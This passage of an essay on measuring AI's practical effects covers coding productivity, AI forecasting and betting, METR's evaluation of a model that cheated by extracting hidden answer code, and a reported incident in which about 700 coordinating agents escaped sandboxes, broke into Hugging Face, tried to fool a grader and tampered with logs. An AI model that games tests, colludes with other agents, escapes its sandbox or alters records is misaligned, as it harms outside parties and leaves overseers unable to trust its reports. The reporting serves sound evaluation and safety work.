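In software, researchers can measure the practical effects of AI at several stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer took the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own took it to 180%.

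Releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by only about 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but downloads did not rise to match, and total use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with what they call weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, and faster coding can't make up for delays in these jobs. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace any of the other. In the standard formula economists use, with equal weights for illustration, this gives

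output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human one. Suppose both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26% unless the people also did more.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) shows a similar gap with earlier tools. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but increased developers' output of online code by only 3.6%. Presumably people would have written most of those functions anyway.

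Total use is a fairly strict test of effectiveness, because people have only so many hours for apps, and a much better calendar could replace a worse one without increasing the total. The weak links are reassuring only where the work depends on other people. A developer needs colleagues to approve a program and customers to install it, but someone breaking into a network needs neither, so the same improvement in coding could have a larger effect there.

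### Forecasts and bets

Forecasting comes closest to a direct test of the inference definition, because the questions cover many subjects and nobody knows the answers yet. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, but projected that the models could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems already matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

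One tournament win doesn't show that AI systems are better than the best people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares tournament results to exhibition matches. But it also describes a real advantage of AI systems, which can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

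Most of these questions are about what will happen, whereas someone making a decision needs to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on questions that begin with "if". Experts consulted for the article expected AI systems to improve gradually at such questions, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. Even a correct answer can mislead, as the hospital forecaster's figures for the drug did.

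A small bet avoids this problem because it hardly affects the event. FutureSearch, whose system placed fifth in the tournament, had made 6% since June on $100,000 invested on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. A developer at Preseen, whose system finished outside the top five, had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. The more accurate forecaster in the tournament therefore earned a much smaller return.

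In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed how accurate predictions can make money. Suppose a bettor can stake any amount at the market's odds without fees, and sizes her bets to make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run. The average number of times her money doubles per bet is then her logarithmic score minus the market's. If the market gives an event a 50% chance and she knows the chance is 60%, she should stake 20% of her money, and she gains 0.029 doublings per bet on average. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes almost 16 doublings, or about 540 such bets.

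A steady advantage over the market could explain the developer's profit, but so could luck. If a million people each staked everything on 16 even bets in a row, about 15 would win them all. Both may well have contributed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also reports a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, while acknowledging that this could be luck. Kelly's calculation stops working as stakes grow, because a large bet changes the odds.

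Other customers use forecasts to make decisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest to buy forecasts, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for a large American company and the British government. None of these customers seems to have published evidence that its decisions improved. *Telling the Future* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making accurate ones.

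### One model, three scores

METR (2026) measures a model's effectiveness in software by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

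| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the examiner counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the examiner leaves out the tasks where it cheated, and 60% if cheating counts as success, even though its behaviour is the same in each case. Cheating fails if the goal is to write working software within the rules, but it works if the goal is to get the test to record a success. The examiner therefore has to decide which goal to measure before saying how effective the model was.

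Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is the right choice for a customer who wants software, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Counting cheating as success overestimates the model. Someone who finds the answers to a 20-hour exam in an unlocked drawer hasn't shown that they can do 20 hours of work.

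Cheating also matters to someone worried about danger, because a system that gets round the rules of a test might get round other restrictions. Even the highest figure doesn't measure this ability, since the figure depends on how long the honest solution would take, not on how hard the cheating was. Measuring the ability to get round restrictions would require a separate test.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Relying on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond others of its time. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions.)

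### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The following month, OpenAI was testing how well agents could attack software. It had placed them in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep programs isolated, but the agents began to work together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the research organization Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

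The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and that about 700 took part in the attack. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

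OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but a company with no part in the test suffered an intrusion. The intrusion couldn't have shown up in the test score, which recorded only whether an agent appeared to have completed its task. Similarly, a score for the coin toss would not have included the fact that the star was enclosed.

Testing agents one at a time could also have missed the danger. Suppose each agent has only a 0.1% chance of finding a way through a barrier. In a test of a single agent, the barrier would almost certainly hold. But among 1,200 agents working independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will get through, and that agent can tell the others how on a shared message board.

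These agents tried to deceive the program that graded their work, which is much like bribing a referee, something Deep Blue would never have done. They kept looking for new ways to reach the same result, which is the behavior that the experiments with the mouse and the cheese test for. Most of their effort was aimed at a test score, so their behavior doesn't establish that they were seeking power for its own sake. But pursuing that score still led them outside the test and into another company's computers.

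About 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack. Some may have had no opportunity to join, and others may not have wanted to, so we can't tell from the overall figures how consistent the agents' dispositions were.

The investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Anyone measuring the practical effects of such agents therefore needs records that the agents can't alter.
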